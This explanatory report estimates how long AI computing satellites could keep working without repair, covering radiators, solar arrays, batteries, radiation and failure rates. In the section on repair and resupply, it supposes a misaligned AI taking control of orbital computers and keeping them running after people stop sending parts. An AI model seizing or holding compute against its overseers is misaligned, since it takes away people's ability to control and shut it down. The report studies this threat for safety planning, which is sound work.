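# Keeping AI computing hardware running in space without human maintenance

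## What is being put into orbit and what has to keep working

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of satellites flying together, that carries computers for training and running AI models. Sunlight powers the computers, and the satellite radiates their heat into space. Several companies, including SpaceX and Google, plan to build such satellites. On Earth, large data centres need a great deal of electricity and water. *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) estimates that a solar panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on the ground.

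A data centre on Earth also has technicians who routinely replace failed boards, pumps and cables, but nobody does this in orbit. How long the computers would keep working depends on what breaks, how often, and whether anything can take the place of the broken part.

The most important parts are the accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs) and their attached memory. This is usually high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of chips mounted beside the processor and holds the model while it runs. Most of the planned satellites would fly in low Earth orbit, at altitudes up to about 2,000 km. Many would use a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and so stays in sunlight almost all the time.

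### From sunlight to waste heat

The satellite gets its power from a solar array, which has to face the sun. If the array stops working, or the satellite can no longer point it, everything else runs on batteries until they are empty. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit needs little battery capacity, but one whose orbit passes through the Earth's shadow needs enough to carry the full load through every eclipse, or else its computers must pause.

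A series of converters then lowers the voltage, because a solar array delivers electricity at a far higher voltage than a chip can take. Each stage turns a little of the power into heat. A failed converter cuts power to everything it supplies, which may be one board or a whole satellite, depending on how the designers divided the wiring.

Computing power is the electrical power that reaches the computers, measured in kilowatts or megawatts. It excludes power used by pumps, converters and other overhead. The difference between computing power and the array's output matters when comparing projects. If a tenth of the output goes to overhead, 1 MW of computing power needs a 1.11 MW array, and nearly all of that 1.11 MW becomes heat on board.

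An accelerator turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. When one fails, the system can lose more than one chip's worth of computing, because operators split a large model across many accelerators that constantly exchange results. The whole group halts until software moves the failed accelerator's share of the model elsewhere. A failed memory stack has much the same effect, because the manufacturer bonds the memory and processor into one package that no robot could take apart.

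A coolant loop carries heat away from the chips. If its pump stops, the chips heat up quickly and protective circuits slow them down or shut them off. A leak is worse because it drains the loop for every computer that shares it.

The heat ends up at the radiator, a panel that gives it off as infrared light. People often say space is attractive because it is cold, and *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) gives the cold as the reason the satellites need no cooling water. But space is also a vacuum, which insulates as it does in a thermos flask. No air or water carries heat away, so the radiator must give off all of it. If the radiator loses part of its surface, the chips must run hotter or the operators must reduce the computing power.

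Solar arrays and radiators tend to degrade gradually, while a failed pump or power converter can immediately shut down everything on its branch. The risks compound because the system needs every component in the chain to work. If each of five components has a 98 per cent chance of lasting a year, the chance that all five last the year is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. Over ten years, at the same yearly failure rate, it falls to 36 per cent. Designers reduce this risk by adding duplicates, such as a second pump or converter.

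Two systems outside the chain can also end the satellite's usefulness if they fail. Thrusters keep it in its orbit against drag from the thin upper atmosphere, and laser links connect it to its neighbours. Google's design calls for links of tens of terabits per second, which requires the satellites to fly kilometres apart or closer. Beals describes an example with 81 satellites inside a radius of 1 km, where the distance between next-nearest neighbours varies between about 100 and 200 metres. In a bench test, Google's engineers have reached 0.8 terabits per second in each direction with one pair of transceivers. A satellite whose link fails can keep computing, but it can no longer work on a model spread across the group.

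### Radiation, faults and failures

Radiation harms chips in two ways. The slower kind of damage depends on total ionizing dose, the radiation energy a chip has absorbed per kilogram of material over its life. Dose is measured in rad (0.01 joules per kilogram) or krad (1,000 rad). The absorbed energy leaves electric charge trapped in the chip's insulating layers, and as the charge builds up, transistors leak current and switch at the wrong voltage. Google expects its chips to absorb 750 rad behind shielding over a five-year mission, less than the dose at which its test chips first behaved abnormally.

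Radiation also causes sudden faults called single-event effects, each triggered by one energetic particle. Most are mild: the particle flips a bit in memory, and the computer either corrects it or keeps running with a wrong value. Some hits freeze a chip until it restarts, and a few destroy a circuit. Latch-up falls between these in severity. The particle creates a short circuit inside the chip, which can burn it out unless the power is cut quickly. Unlike dose damage, which builds up over time, a single-event effect can happen as easily on the first day as in the tenth year.

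Designers can use radiation-hardened chips, which are designed and tested to work under doses and particle hits that would disturb or destroy ordinary ones. Commercial chips are made for use on Earth and have no such protection, and the accelerators that companies now want to fly are based on commercial designs. Designers can also add some protection around the chip instead of inside it. SiliconANGLE (2026), writing about an earlier NVIDIA space module, points to lockstep processing, which uses two chips to do the work of one. Both perform the same calculation, and a mismatch reveals an error.

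A fault that a restart clears does not count as a failure when calculating lifetime. The failure rate is the expected share of working units of a given kind that fail permanently in a year. If it stays constant at *f*, the share still working after *t* years is (1 − *f*)*ᵗ*. At 5 per cent a year, 60 per cent of the accelerators still work after ten years and 36 per cent after twenty. The rate is seldom constant in real hardware, because weak units fail early and old ones wear out at around the same time.

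The formula also assumes that units fail independently. Duplicates give much less protection against a common-cause failure, in which one event, such as a faulty software update or a shared coolant leak, disables many units at once. If two pumps each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a year, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. If they share a controller with a 3 per cent chance of failing, the controller is three times as likely to stop both pumps.

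### With repair and without it

Everything about lifetime turns on what happens after a part fails, and there are three cases to keep apart.

An unserviced satellite is never repaired. It starts with whatever duplicate hardware its builders gave it, and its computing capacity declines over time.

In the stock-only case, robots work with a fixed store of spares. They need replaceable units, which are modules built so that a robot can remove one and fit a spare. With 1,000 accelerators and an annual failure rate of 5 per cent, about 50 fail each year, so 200 spares last roughly four years. After that, the decline is the same as in the unserviced case. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the robots do not fail and that spares do not degrade in storage.

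The size of the replaceable unit also affects how many spares are needed. If each unit holds eight accelerators and the robots replace any unit with at least one dead accelerator, they will replace about 42 units in the first year, removing about 336 accelerators to get rid of 50 dead ones. Waiting until several accelerators in a unit have died saves spares but leaves less computing capacity in the meantime.

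In the resupplied case, robots receive regular deliveries from Earth. They can keep the 1,000 accelerators running indefinitely if about 50 working replacements arrive each year, along with pumps, converters and parts for the robots. Current plans for large constellations come closest to this case, but they would replace whole satellites rather than individual parts. Some objections to SpaceX's plan concern the effect on the atmosphere of so many old satellites burning up.

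Resupply requires factories, rockets and people willing to launch them, which raises a question for AI safety. Suppose a misaligned AI, a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend, gained control of computers in space and people on Earth then stopped sending parts. Could it keep enough of the computers working to remain capable, and for how long?

### What flies and what companies have announced

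By December 2026, there were very large plans for computing in orbit, but the hardware there was small. Starcloud, an American startup, launched Starcloud-1 in November 2025 with one NVIDIA H100, a GPU made for data centres on Earth, and used it to run and train small AI models. Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026) lists Starcloud among six companies working with NVIDIA to power their missions. The article covers NVIDIA's March 2026 announcement of the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a computer meant to run large language models in orbit.

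SpaceX has the largest plan. On 30 January 2026 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, for a system of up to one million computing satellites. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), they would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km, some in sun-synchronous orbits, which include dawn-dusk orbits, and others in orbits inclined 30 degrees to the equator. Satellites in the inclined orbits would pass regularly through the Earth's shadow. SpaceX's March reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), describes the satellites as solar-powered and cooled by radiating heat, the same chain from solar array to radiator.

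The FCC approved the system, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the approved orbits reach only to 1,002 km and that the satellites are 70 to 75 metres in size. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines, but the FCC still set some. According to Smith, they require one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by November 2035, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) adds that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million.

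One of its conditions requires SpaceX to report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has removed from operation. These reports could give outsiders their first data on how long computing satellites last, although satellite counts leave out accelerators that fail inside a working satellite. SpaceX already has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, according to Newsweek. The company built them to carry internet traffic, so they show that it can run a very large fleet but provide much less evidence about how AI hardware ages.

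On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, the computer for the first of the new satellites, which it is designing with SpaceX. It holds the contents of a Vera Rubin NVL72, one of NVIDIA's current data-centre systems. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*, it fits 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into about a third of the normal size, and launch is planned for 2027. An earlier Russian-language report, ServerNews' *SpaceX и NVIDIA разрабатывают вариант Vera Rubin NVL72 специально для космоса* (2026), gives the last quarter of 2027, with larger numbers to follow in 2028. NVIDIA calls the design "space-qualified", which generally means that a product has passed the tests for launch and for a given orbit. The term is looser than "radiation-hardened". The tight packing saves room in the rocket but probably makes repair harder,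 because a robot needs clearance around whatever it removes.

Google's Project Suncatcher is at an earlier stage, and its engineers have published more about it. The November 2025 design uses clusters of TPU satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit, and Beals lists heat management and the reliability of hardware in orbit among the unsolved problems. At that time, Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027 with Planet, a company that operates imaging satellites. A year later it ordered a bigger launch, the project's first on a heavy-lift rocket (Beals, 2026, *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*). Blue Origin's New Glenn will carry the satellites, with a target date in the first quarter of 2029. Each satellite should provide about as much computing as a data-centre rack, according to *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite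 Launch* (EconoTimes, 2026).

These plans, and any hope of regular resupply, depend on cheap launches. Google projects that launch prices will fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, at which point launching and running a data centre in space could cost about as much as the energy alone for one on Earth. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says Starmind depends on full reuse of Starship, the company's largest rocket. SpaceX has now caught a Starship after an orbital flight for the first time, which is a real step towards reuse, but still far from the flight rate that a million satellites would need. SpaceX has been more guarded with its investors, warning them that computing in orbit is unproven and may never pay, according to a Reuters report cited in Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

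### Where an answer could come from

Nobody has yet run a large AI computer in orbit for years without repair, so there are only several kinds of indirect evidence about how long one would last. The most reliable are engineering calculations, such as the radiator area needed for a megawatt or the radiation dose that gets through a given thickness of metal. These calculations apply even to machines that nobody has built, but they don't account for bad solder joints or software bugs. Site studies apply the same physics to a particular place, such as the Moon, where soil can serve as a shield.

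Laboratory tests expose real chips to particle beams that deliver years of radiation dose in hours, but they usually cover only a few chips and one type of particle at a time. Records from spacecraft and from data centres on Earth count failures from every cause, but the spacecraft mostly carried older, tougher electronics, and the data centres had technicians. Models combine these data to estimate how much computing power survives over time, and a poor guess at one failure rate can distort the whole estimate. The question about a misaligned AI also requires an estimate of how many accelerators such a system would need to remain capable. That number depends on software as well as hardware, and it is falling as AI models become more efficient.

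## How large the radiators must be, by calculation

A satellite has no air or water around it, so almost all its heat has to leave as infrared radiation. It could also shed heat by venting hot matter, such as steam from boiling water, but removing 1.25 MW that way would use about 45 tonnes of water a day. Laser links also carry away energy, but far too little to matter on a satellite full of accelerators.

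### From temperature to area

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

*P* = εσ*AT*⁴

*A* is the area in square metres, *T* is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that a real surface gives off at the same temperature, and good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

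A radiator in orbit does worse than this. The satellite's own solar arrays block part of its view of deep space, and on the Moon the warm ground would block more. The panel also absorbs direct sunlight, sunlight reflected from the Earth, and the Earth's own infrared. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, puts these effects into one formula for the area:

*A* = *P* / (ε*F*σ*T*⁴ − *q*)

*F* is the view factor, the fraction of the panel's view that is cold space, and *q* is the heat the panel absorbs per square metre. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses 0.85 for *F* and 150 watts for *q*.

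For a cluster with 1 MW of computing power, Turyshev adds a quarter for pumps, converters and other overhead, so the radiators must shed 1.25 MW. At 300 K (27°C), a perfect emitter gives off 459 watts per square metre, and a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 gives off 413. Without losses, a panel radiating from one face would need an area of 1,250,000 / 413, or about 3,020 square metres. A panel radiating from both faces would need half that. With Turyshev's losses, each square metre of face sheds only 201 watts, so the required area roughly doubles in both cases.

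| Panel temperature | One face, no losses | Both faces, no losses | One face, with losses | Both faces, with losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 3,020 m² | 1,510 m² | 6,210 m² | 3,100 m² |
| 333 K (60°C) | 1,990 m² | 1,000 m² | 3,260 m² | 1,630 m² |
| 350 K (77°C) | 1,630 m² | 820 m² | 2,500 m² | 1,250 m² |

Turyshev's own figure is 2,500 square metres, about the area of six basketball courts. It assumes a panel at 350 K and counts only one face. The columns for two faces assume that both have an equally clear view of space, which is impossible for a radiator mounted on the back of a solar array.

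Longest Path Search's blog post *Cooling in space* (2026) treats the radiator as a nearly perfect emitter at 330 K, ignores absorbed heat, and finds that it needs about 22 per cent of the area behind the solar panels. In Turyshev's design the share is 44 per cent. These simplifications explain part of the difference. The rest comes from the solar panels, which the blog post assumes deliver 150 watts per square metre and Turyshev assumes deliver 300. More efficient panels reduce the size of the array but not the heat to be removed, so the radiator is larger relative to the array. In both designs, the radiator is still smaller than the array.

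### How hot the panels can run

The heat a panel radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a small increase in temperature greatly reduces the area needed. A panel 10 per cent hotter (in kelvin) radiates 46 per cent more. The reduction in area is larger if the panel also absorbs heat, because the absorbed heat stays the same while the radiated heat grows. Going from 300 K to 333 K cuts the area by nearly half with Turyshev's losses, and by about a third without them.

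The chip sets the limit. Heat only flows from hot to cold, so each stage on the way out has to be cooler than the one before. The temperature falls between the chip and the lid of its package, again at the cold plate (the metal block through which the coolant runs), again along the coolant loop, and once more inside the panel. Written as a sum:

*T*(chip) = *T*(panel) + Δ*T*(package) + Δ*T*(cold plate) + Δ*T*(loop) + Δ*T*(inside panel)

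Turyshev points out that a panel at 350 K is already at 77°C before any of these drops. Two studies arrive at a ceiling of about 60°C for the coolant, although they assume different chip temperature limits and different drops between chip and coolant. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study from a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI, modern chips slow themselves down at 83 to 85°C, and coolant is usually 15 to 25°C below the chip. In *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026) start from NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which they put at 85 to 90°C with coolant at 45°C, a drop of at least 40°C, but they also allow the chip to reach 105°C.

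On either set of numbers, Turyshev's 350 K panel is too hot for today's accelerators. The table's 333 K (60°C) row is a better guide, and at that temperature his formula gives 3,260 square metres, 30 per cent more than his headline figure. Gaalema and colleagues list the Rubin GPU at 1.8 kW, so the 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin NVL72, the data-centre system that NVIDIA is adapting for SpaceX's satellites, would draw about 130 kW. With a quarter added for overhead, the GPUs alone would need about 420 square metres of radiating face at 60°C.

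Running the coolant at its maximum temperature may not reduce the radiator area. Hot transistors leak more current and need a higher voltage, so the same computation takes more energy. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that raising the coolant from 45 to 60°C increases the energy per token (a word or piece of a word that a language model produces) by 29 per cent. The panel radiates only 20 per cent more per square metre, so on these numbers the hotter design needs slightly more radiator area for the same output, and a bigger solar array as well. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated from a single published operating point, so the exact temperature at which hotter coolant stops reducing the area is uncertain, but hotter panels clearly save less area than the fourth power suggests.

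A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, could avoid the limit by keeping the panels hotter than the chips. It would need extra power and add a compressor that can break. Forethought's first estimate was that these drawbacks would outweigh the benefit.

### Why the mass estimates differ

Estimates of radiator mass vary far more than estimates of area. The usual measure is the heat a radiator sheds per kilogram, counting the mass of its plumbing. Forethought puts the International Space Station's radiators at about 13 watts per kilogram and its own design at about 175, or 360 in a lighter, warmer version. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) lists about 15 tonnes of radiator panels per megawatt of computing power, or 83 watts per kilogram. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin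 and colleagues, 2025) proposes thousands of small computers strung along a cable, each with a 5 kg radiator that sheds 2 kW, or 400 watts per kilogram.

| Estimate | Heat shed per kilogram | Radiator mass per MW of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Space station, as Forethought reckons it | 13 W | 96 t |
| Turyshev, August 2026 | 83 W | 15 t |
| Turyshev, May 2026 | 100 W | 12.5 t |
| Forethought, panel at 20°C | 175 W | 7 t |
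| Gaalema and colleagues | about 190 W | 7 t |
| Forethought, panel at 40°C | 360 W | 3.5 t |
| Bargatin and colleagues | 400 W | 3 t |

All the masses assume 1.25 MW of heat, except for the design by Gaalema and colleagues, which has no pumps and much less overhead.

At the space station's watts per kilogram, the radiators alone would weigh more than Turyshev's entire 1 MW system, which he puts at 34 to 59 tonnes. Forethought attributes the station's low figure partly to temperature. The station's ammonia leaves its radiators at about −40°C, and a panel at 20°C emits 2.5 times as much heat as one at −40°C. Lighter construction has to supply the remaining factor of more than five. Forethought assumes carbon-fibre panels at 2.4 kg per square metre and adds 50% for pipes and pumps. The best support for this is the carbon-composite radiators that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center built and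 tested on the ground. Forethought infers about 90 watts per kilogram from those tests, roughly half of what its design needs.

Forethought also makes a small mistake in its own favour by assuming that the panel absorbs only 9 per cent of the infrared arriving from the Earth. That figure is right for sunlight on white paint, but a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, so the share should be about 92 per cent. Correcting this lowers the result by about 8 per cent, from 175 to about 160 watts per kilogram. However, the formula also understates the result by assuming that one face is in full sun, when a satellite could hold the panel edge-on to the sun.

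Turyshev calculates that a panel at 77°C rejects 100 watts of heat per kilogram, while Forethought calculates 175 for one at 20°C. If Turyshev's panel ran at 20°C and used both faces, it would reject only about 68 watts per kilogram, so the gap widens to a factor of 2.6 at the same temperature. Most of that gap comes from Turyshev's larger allowance for absorbed heat and blocked views. The rest comes from his heavier panels, which weigh 5 kg per square metre against Forethought's 3.6 with plumbing. Turyshev's own two figures differ because the August paper counts 100 replaceable panels of 150 kg each, which is 15 tonnes in total or 6 kg per square metre, although an appendix to the same paper repeats the earlier 12.5 tonnes.

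Gaalema and colleagues save mass differently, by spreading the chips over the back of the solar array, with one small computer on each 2.9-square-metre panel, so that heat doesn't have to travel far. The radiator accounts for 2.4 of the panel's 3.15 kg per square metre, but it also supports the solar cells, so the panel needs no separate frame. They calculate 112.5 kW per tonne for the complete satellite, or about 9 tonnes per megawatt. That figure depends on custom versions of nearly every component, and no one has built any of them.

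Thin walls and few valves make a radiator lighter but less able to survive damage, which is a serious drawback when nobody will repair it. Turyshev gives a plausible range of 2 to 10 kg per square metre, including structure and puncture protection. The radiator that Bargatin and colleagues propose has a mass of 0.8 kg per square metre, the same as a sheet of aluminium 0.3 mm thick.

### What can fail when nobody is there

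A pumped loop can carry heat a long way, so designers can put the radiators far from the chips. It needs a strong flow. Water that warms by 10 degrees must flow at 30 kg per second to carry 1.25 MW. Letting the coolant boil at the chip and condense in the panel reduces the flow needed, but Turyshev warns that it makes faults harder to manage. In either design, a pump can wear out, a valve can stick, and a leak or puncture can empty the loop. Water can also freeze and burst a pipe if the computers stop and the panel cools. Bargatin and colleagues rely on constant sunlight to prevent this, which works only while the satellite stays in the right orbit.

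Turyshev limits the damage by giving each 100 kW satellite in his cluster at least four separate coolant loops and about ten radiator panels. Losing one panel removes about a tenth of the satellite's cooling, so the operators must cut its power by about a tenth or let the remaining panels run about 7 degrees hotter.

For one megawatt, he also assumes 40 pumps failing at 4 per cent a year, 300 valves and controllers at 0.6 per cent, and 100 panels at 0.1 per cent. These are design targets rather than measurements, and he expects robots to replace whatever breaks. Without the robots, about 27 of the pumps, 282 of the valves and controllers, and 99 of the panels would still work after ten years. If every satellite has four loops, 40 pumps is one per loop. Unless the loops can share pumps, a third of the cooling would then be gone by that point, even with nearly all the panels intact.

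A heat pipe needs no pump. It is a sealed tube in which a liquid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, and a wick draws it back. It has no moving parts to wear out, but it stops working if the seal leaks, if the fluid freezes, or if stray gas collects at the cold end and blocks the vapour. Gaalema and colleagues use a flat version called a vapour chamber, which covers the whole back of each panel. It can spread heat only about a metre, so their design needs a separate computer on each panel.

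The 16 MW satellite has some 16,000 of these chambers. If one leaks, the satellite loses about 1 kW and the other chambers keep working. However, the whole back wall of each chamber holds fluid and is only a quarter of a millimetre thick, so almost any hole through it ends that panel's cooling. The chambers also have to start up correctly. One option in the design is to launch them full of helium, let it escape through a small valve, and then release the water. A flaw in that valve or in a seal could affect thousands of panels in the same way, which would be a common-cause failure.

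The simplest radiator is a solid sheet that conducts heat outwards. It has no fluid that could leak, but it works only over short distances. In an aluminium sheet 1 mm thick that sheds 500 watts per square metre, the temperature falls by about 12 degrees over the first 10 cm from the heat source. Shedding heat at the same rate over 50 cm would require a drop of more than 300 degrees, so the outer part would hardly radiate. Graphite conducts heat several times better than aluminium, and Bargatin and colleagues use it for fins between their water tubes. An accelerator that draws a kilowatt or more still needs a fluid to spread its heat over a large enough surface. The radiators that Forethought calls passive also have coolant loops and pumps.

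For a satellite that cannot be repaired, many small sealed units appear safer than a few large pumped loops because each fault would affect only a small part of the cooling system. Pumped loops suit a station with robots and spare pumps. Neither design has a flight record at this scale, so this comparison is based on how each would fail, not on measured failure rates.

### A minute without coolant

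Turyshev calculates how quickly a module overheats when its coolant stops flowing. The module weighs 25 kg, draws 5 kW, and needs about 500 joules to warm each kilogram by one degree. It therefore heats up at 5,000 / (25 × 500) = 0.4 degrees per second. If it normally runs 25 degrees below its limit, it reaches the limit in about a minute.

The minute is an average over the whole module, but the chips warm first because they are its lightest and hottest part. Turyshev wants onboard hardware to cut the power within a few seconds at most, because moving the work to another computer takes too long to protect the chip and a command from the ground could arrive too late. If the cut-off works, the module survives and the cluster loses 5 kW until coolant flows again. If it fails, a stopped pump can destroy healthy accelerators. One loop may serve many modules, so each module needs its own cut-off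 sensor and switch.

### Where the formulas stop

No radiator as large and as light as these designs require has flown, as Forethought acknowledges of its own panels. The formulas give the area needed on the first day in orbit with good confidence, but they cannot be used to predict whether hundreds of square metres of thin panel will unfold without tearing a coolant line, or how many seals will leak after years of heating and cooling.

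They also do not account for the surface ageing. Forethought's white paint absorbs 9 per cent of sunlight when new. If it darkened until it absorbed 20 per cent, a panel at 20°C with one face to the sun would shed 465 watts per square metre instead of 633, and the computers would have to use about a quarter less power or run hotter. The time the paint would take to darken that much depends on the paint, the orbit and what the satellite's own materials deposit on the panel.

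## What solar arrays, batteries and reactors can supply over time

A 1 MW cluster that sheds 1.25 MW of heat needs 1.25 MW of electricity. That power can come from solar panels and batteries or, far from the Sun or on a surface with long nights, from a nuclear reactor. All of these degrade with age, so the output left after five, ten or twenty years matters more than the output at launch.

### Sizing the array

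Turyshev calculates the array's area with a formula that allows for shadow, losses and ageing:

*A* = *P* / (*c* × *w*) × [1 + (1 − *f*) / (*f* × *b*)] / *e*

*P* is the electrical load, *w* is the power from each square metre of panel in full sun, and *c* is the share that gets through the converters. The term in square brackets accounts for eclipses. The array must run the computers and recharge the batteries during the fraction *f* of the time that the satellite is in sunlight, and the batteries return only a share *b* of the energy put into them. The last factor, *e*, is the fraction of its original output that the array still produces at the end of the mission. Dividing by *e* makes the array larger than needed at launch so that it still produces just enough power after it has degraded.

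With Turyshev's values, the calculation for 1 MW of computing power runs as follows:

- 1,250,000 W / (0.92 × 300 W/m²) = 4,529 m² for the load alone
- 4,529 × 1.058 = 4,794 m² with 95 per cent sunlight and batteries that return 90 per cent
- 4,794 / 0.85 = 5,640 m² with a 15 per cent loss of output by the end

At 300 watts per square metre, Turyshev's cluster would need an array of about 5,600 square metres, or a square 75 metres on a side. That output is 22 per cent of the incoming sunlight, which seems high for low-cost hardware. Forethought estimates from the specifications of SpaceX's Starlink V3 communications satellite that its 257-square-metre array delivers 50.4 kW, or 196 watts per square metre. At that output, Turyshev's cluster would need about 8,600 square metres. His 15 per cent loss may be too high or too low, depending on the type of cell.

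### How radiation wears out solar cells

Sunlight frees electrons inside a solar cell, and the cell delivers current only if those electrons reach its contacts. Protons and fast electrons from space knock atoms out of the crystal, and the resulting defects trap some of the freed electrons. Slow protons do the most harm because they stop inside the cell and displace many atoms near the end of their path. A cover glass a tenth of a millimetre thick stops most of these slow protons, but it adds weight, and ultraviolet light can darken the glue beneath it.

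Radiation degrades silicon more than the materials in space-grade cells. Silicon absorbs light weakly, so a silicon cell has to be thick, and electrons have to travel far through it. Triple-junction cells stack three thin layers, each tuned to a different part of the spectrum, so electrons travel much shorter distances.

Forethought assumes that commercial silicon cells lose 8 per cent of their output a year. For triple-junction cells, it cites measurements from Gaofen-3, a Chinese radar satellite whose cells lost about 0.18 per cent a year, or 1.4 per cent in eight years. The table shows the results of Turyshev's formula at both rates. The calculation uses his values of 300 watts per square metre and 100 watts per kilogram of array for both types, so that only the ageing differs.

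| Cells and mission length | Output left | Area for 1 MW | Array mass per kW of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-junction, 5 years | 99% | 4,840 m² | 14.5 kg |
| Triple-junction, 10 years | 98% | 4,880 m² | 14.6 kg |
| Triple-junction, 20 years | 96% | 4,970 m² | 14.9 kg |
| Silicon, 5 years | 66% | 7,270 m² | 22 kg |
| Silicon, 10 years | 43% | 11,040 m² | 33 kg |
| Silicon, 20 years | 19% | 25,410 m² | 76 kg |

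Turyshev's 15 per cent margin would last less than two years at the silicon rate and 90 years at Gaofen-3's rate. The Gaofen-3 data cover only eight years, too short a period to support a 90-year projection.

Flight data support the low rate of loss better than the high one. Forethought's evidence for silicon comes from CubeSats, very small satellites, flying at about 500 km with hardly any cover glass. They lost 10 to 15 per cent of their output in the first six months, whereas a steady loss of 8 per cent a year would have been only 4 per cent over that time. To match 8 per cent a year over five years, the loss would have to slow to about 6 per cent a year after the first six months. Some slowing is likely, because output usually falls with the logarithm of the accumulated particle dose, steeply at first and then more gently. Compounding an 8 per cent annual loss over twenty years is therefore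 probably too pessimistic.

Astronauts deployed the International Space Station's first silicon arrays in December 2000 with a design life of 15 years, and the arrays were still supplying power more than 20 years later. If they had lost 8 per cent of their output each year, they would have been down to a fifth of it by then. The station flies lower, at about 400 km, where the radiation is milder, and its cells have proper cover glass. So silicon can last for decades if its builders protect it, but they have little reason to do so on a satellite they plan to replace after five years.

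The reason to choose silicon cells is their low price. Forethought puts commercial silicon at $0.20 to $0.50 per watt and triple-junction cells at $50 to $100 per watt. The cluster would need about 1.5 MW of triple-junction cells at launch, costing $75 million to $150 million. That is several times the roughly $26 million Forethought allows for the computers.

An owner who accepts a slow decline in computing capacity does not need to oversize the array. Forethought assumes that about 9 per cent of the chips fail each year, which would leave 62 per cent of them working after five years, when the silicon array still produces 66 per cent of its original output. Failed chips draw no power, so on these assumptions the array would always produce enough for the chips that still work.

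### Batteries and the Earth's shadow

At 550 km, a satellite whose orbital plane points towards the Sun spends up to 35.6 minutes of every 95-minute orbit in shadow. Its array has less time to collect the same energy, so it has to be about 8,840 square metres, more than 50% larger than Turyshev's. The batteries have to deliver 0.73 MWh to supply 1.25 MW for 35 minutes.

Their mass depends on how deeply each eclipse drains them:

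*M* = *E* / (*g* × *d* × *k*)

Here *E* is the energy needed, *g* is the energy a new battery stores per kilogram, *d* is the fraction the satellite uses before recharging, and *k* is the share of the original capacity left at the end of the mission. Turyshev's ranges are 150 to 265 watt-hours per kilogram for *g*, 30 to 80 per cent for *d*, and 70 to 90 per cent for *k*. If *g* is 200 watt-hours per kilogram and *k* is 80 per cent, the battery weighs 5.7 tonnes when the satellite uses 80 per cent of its charge before recharging, 9.1 tonnes when it uses half, and 15 tonnes when it uses 30 per cent.

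The heavier batteries last longer because each eclipse drains a smaller share of their charge. Whenever a lithium-ion cell charges or discharges, lithium moves between its electrodes, which swell and shrink until they crack. Side reactions also use up some of the lithium and thicken a film that slows the rest. Deep discharges speed up this damage. A battery in low orbit discharges during about 5,500 eclipses a year, and ordinary cells withstand only a few thousand deep cycles, so a battery of 5 or 6 tonnes could wear out within a year. A battery meant to run unattended for ten years has to survive 55,000 cycles and should weigh close to 15 tonnes.

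Shallow discharge helped the Hubble Space Telescope's original nickel-hydrogen batteries last from 1990 until astronauts replaced them in 2009, roughly 100,000 orbits. They used only about a tenth of their charge on each orbit. If the cluster's lithium-ion batteries were limited to the same depth of discharge, they would weigh 46 tonnes, about as much as the rest of Turyshev's 1 MW system.

A dawn-dusk orbit removes most of this burden. A satellite in this orbit at 600 km stays out of the Earth's shadow for most of the year, and Turyshev lists its eclipses as approximately zero. However, the Earth's axis is tilted, so the satellite does pass through the shadow around one solstice. Turyshev's eclipse formula gives a season of about three months, with up to 21 minutes of darkness per orbit. Averaged over the year, the satellite is in sunlight about 96 per cent of the time, close to the 95 per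 cent he uses for the array. It goes through about 1,400 eclipses a year instead of 5,500, and its operators could slow the computers during the eclipse season.

If the thrusters stop, the satellite sinks and its orbital plane drifts away from the line between day and night, so long eclipses return when the batteries are old. The mission can continue without working batteries if the satellite is wired to start up directly from its solar array. AMSAT-OSCAR 7, an amateur radio satellite launched in 1974, stopped working in 1981 when its batteries short-circuited. It started working again in 2002, apparently because the short circuit had opened, and has since run whenever it is in sunlight. A computing satellite wired to do the same could lose only the dark part of each orbit.

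### Further from the Sun

Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. At *d* times the Earth's distance, each square metre receives 1,361 / *d*² watts, and an array has to be *d*² times as large for the same output.

| Location | Distance (Earth = 1) | Sunlight per m² | Array for 1 MW | Array mass per kW of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit | 1 | 1,361 W | 5,640 m² | 17 kg |
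| Mars | 1.52 | 589 W | 13,000 m² | 39 kg |
| Middle of the asteroid belt | 2.7 | 187 W | 41,000 m² | 123 kg |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 50 W | 153,000 m² | 457 kg |

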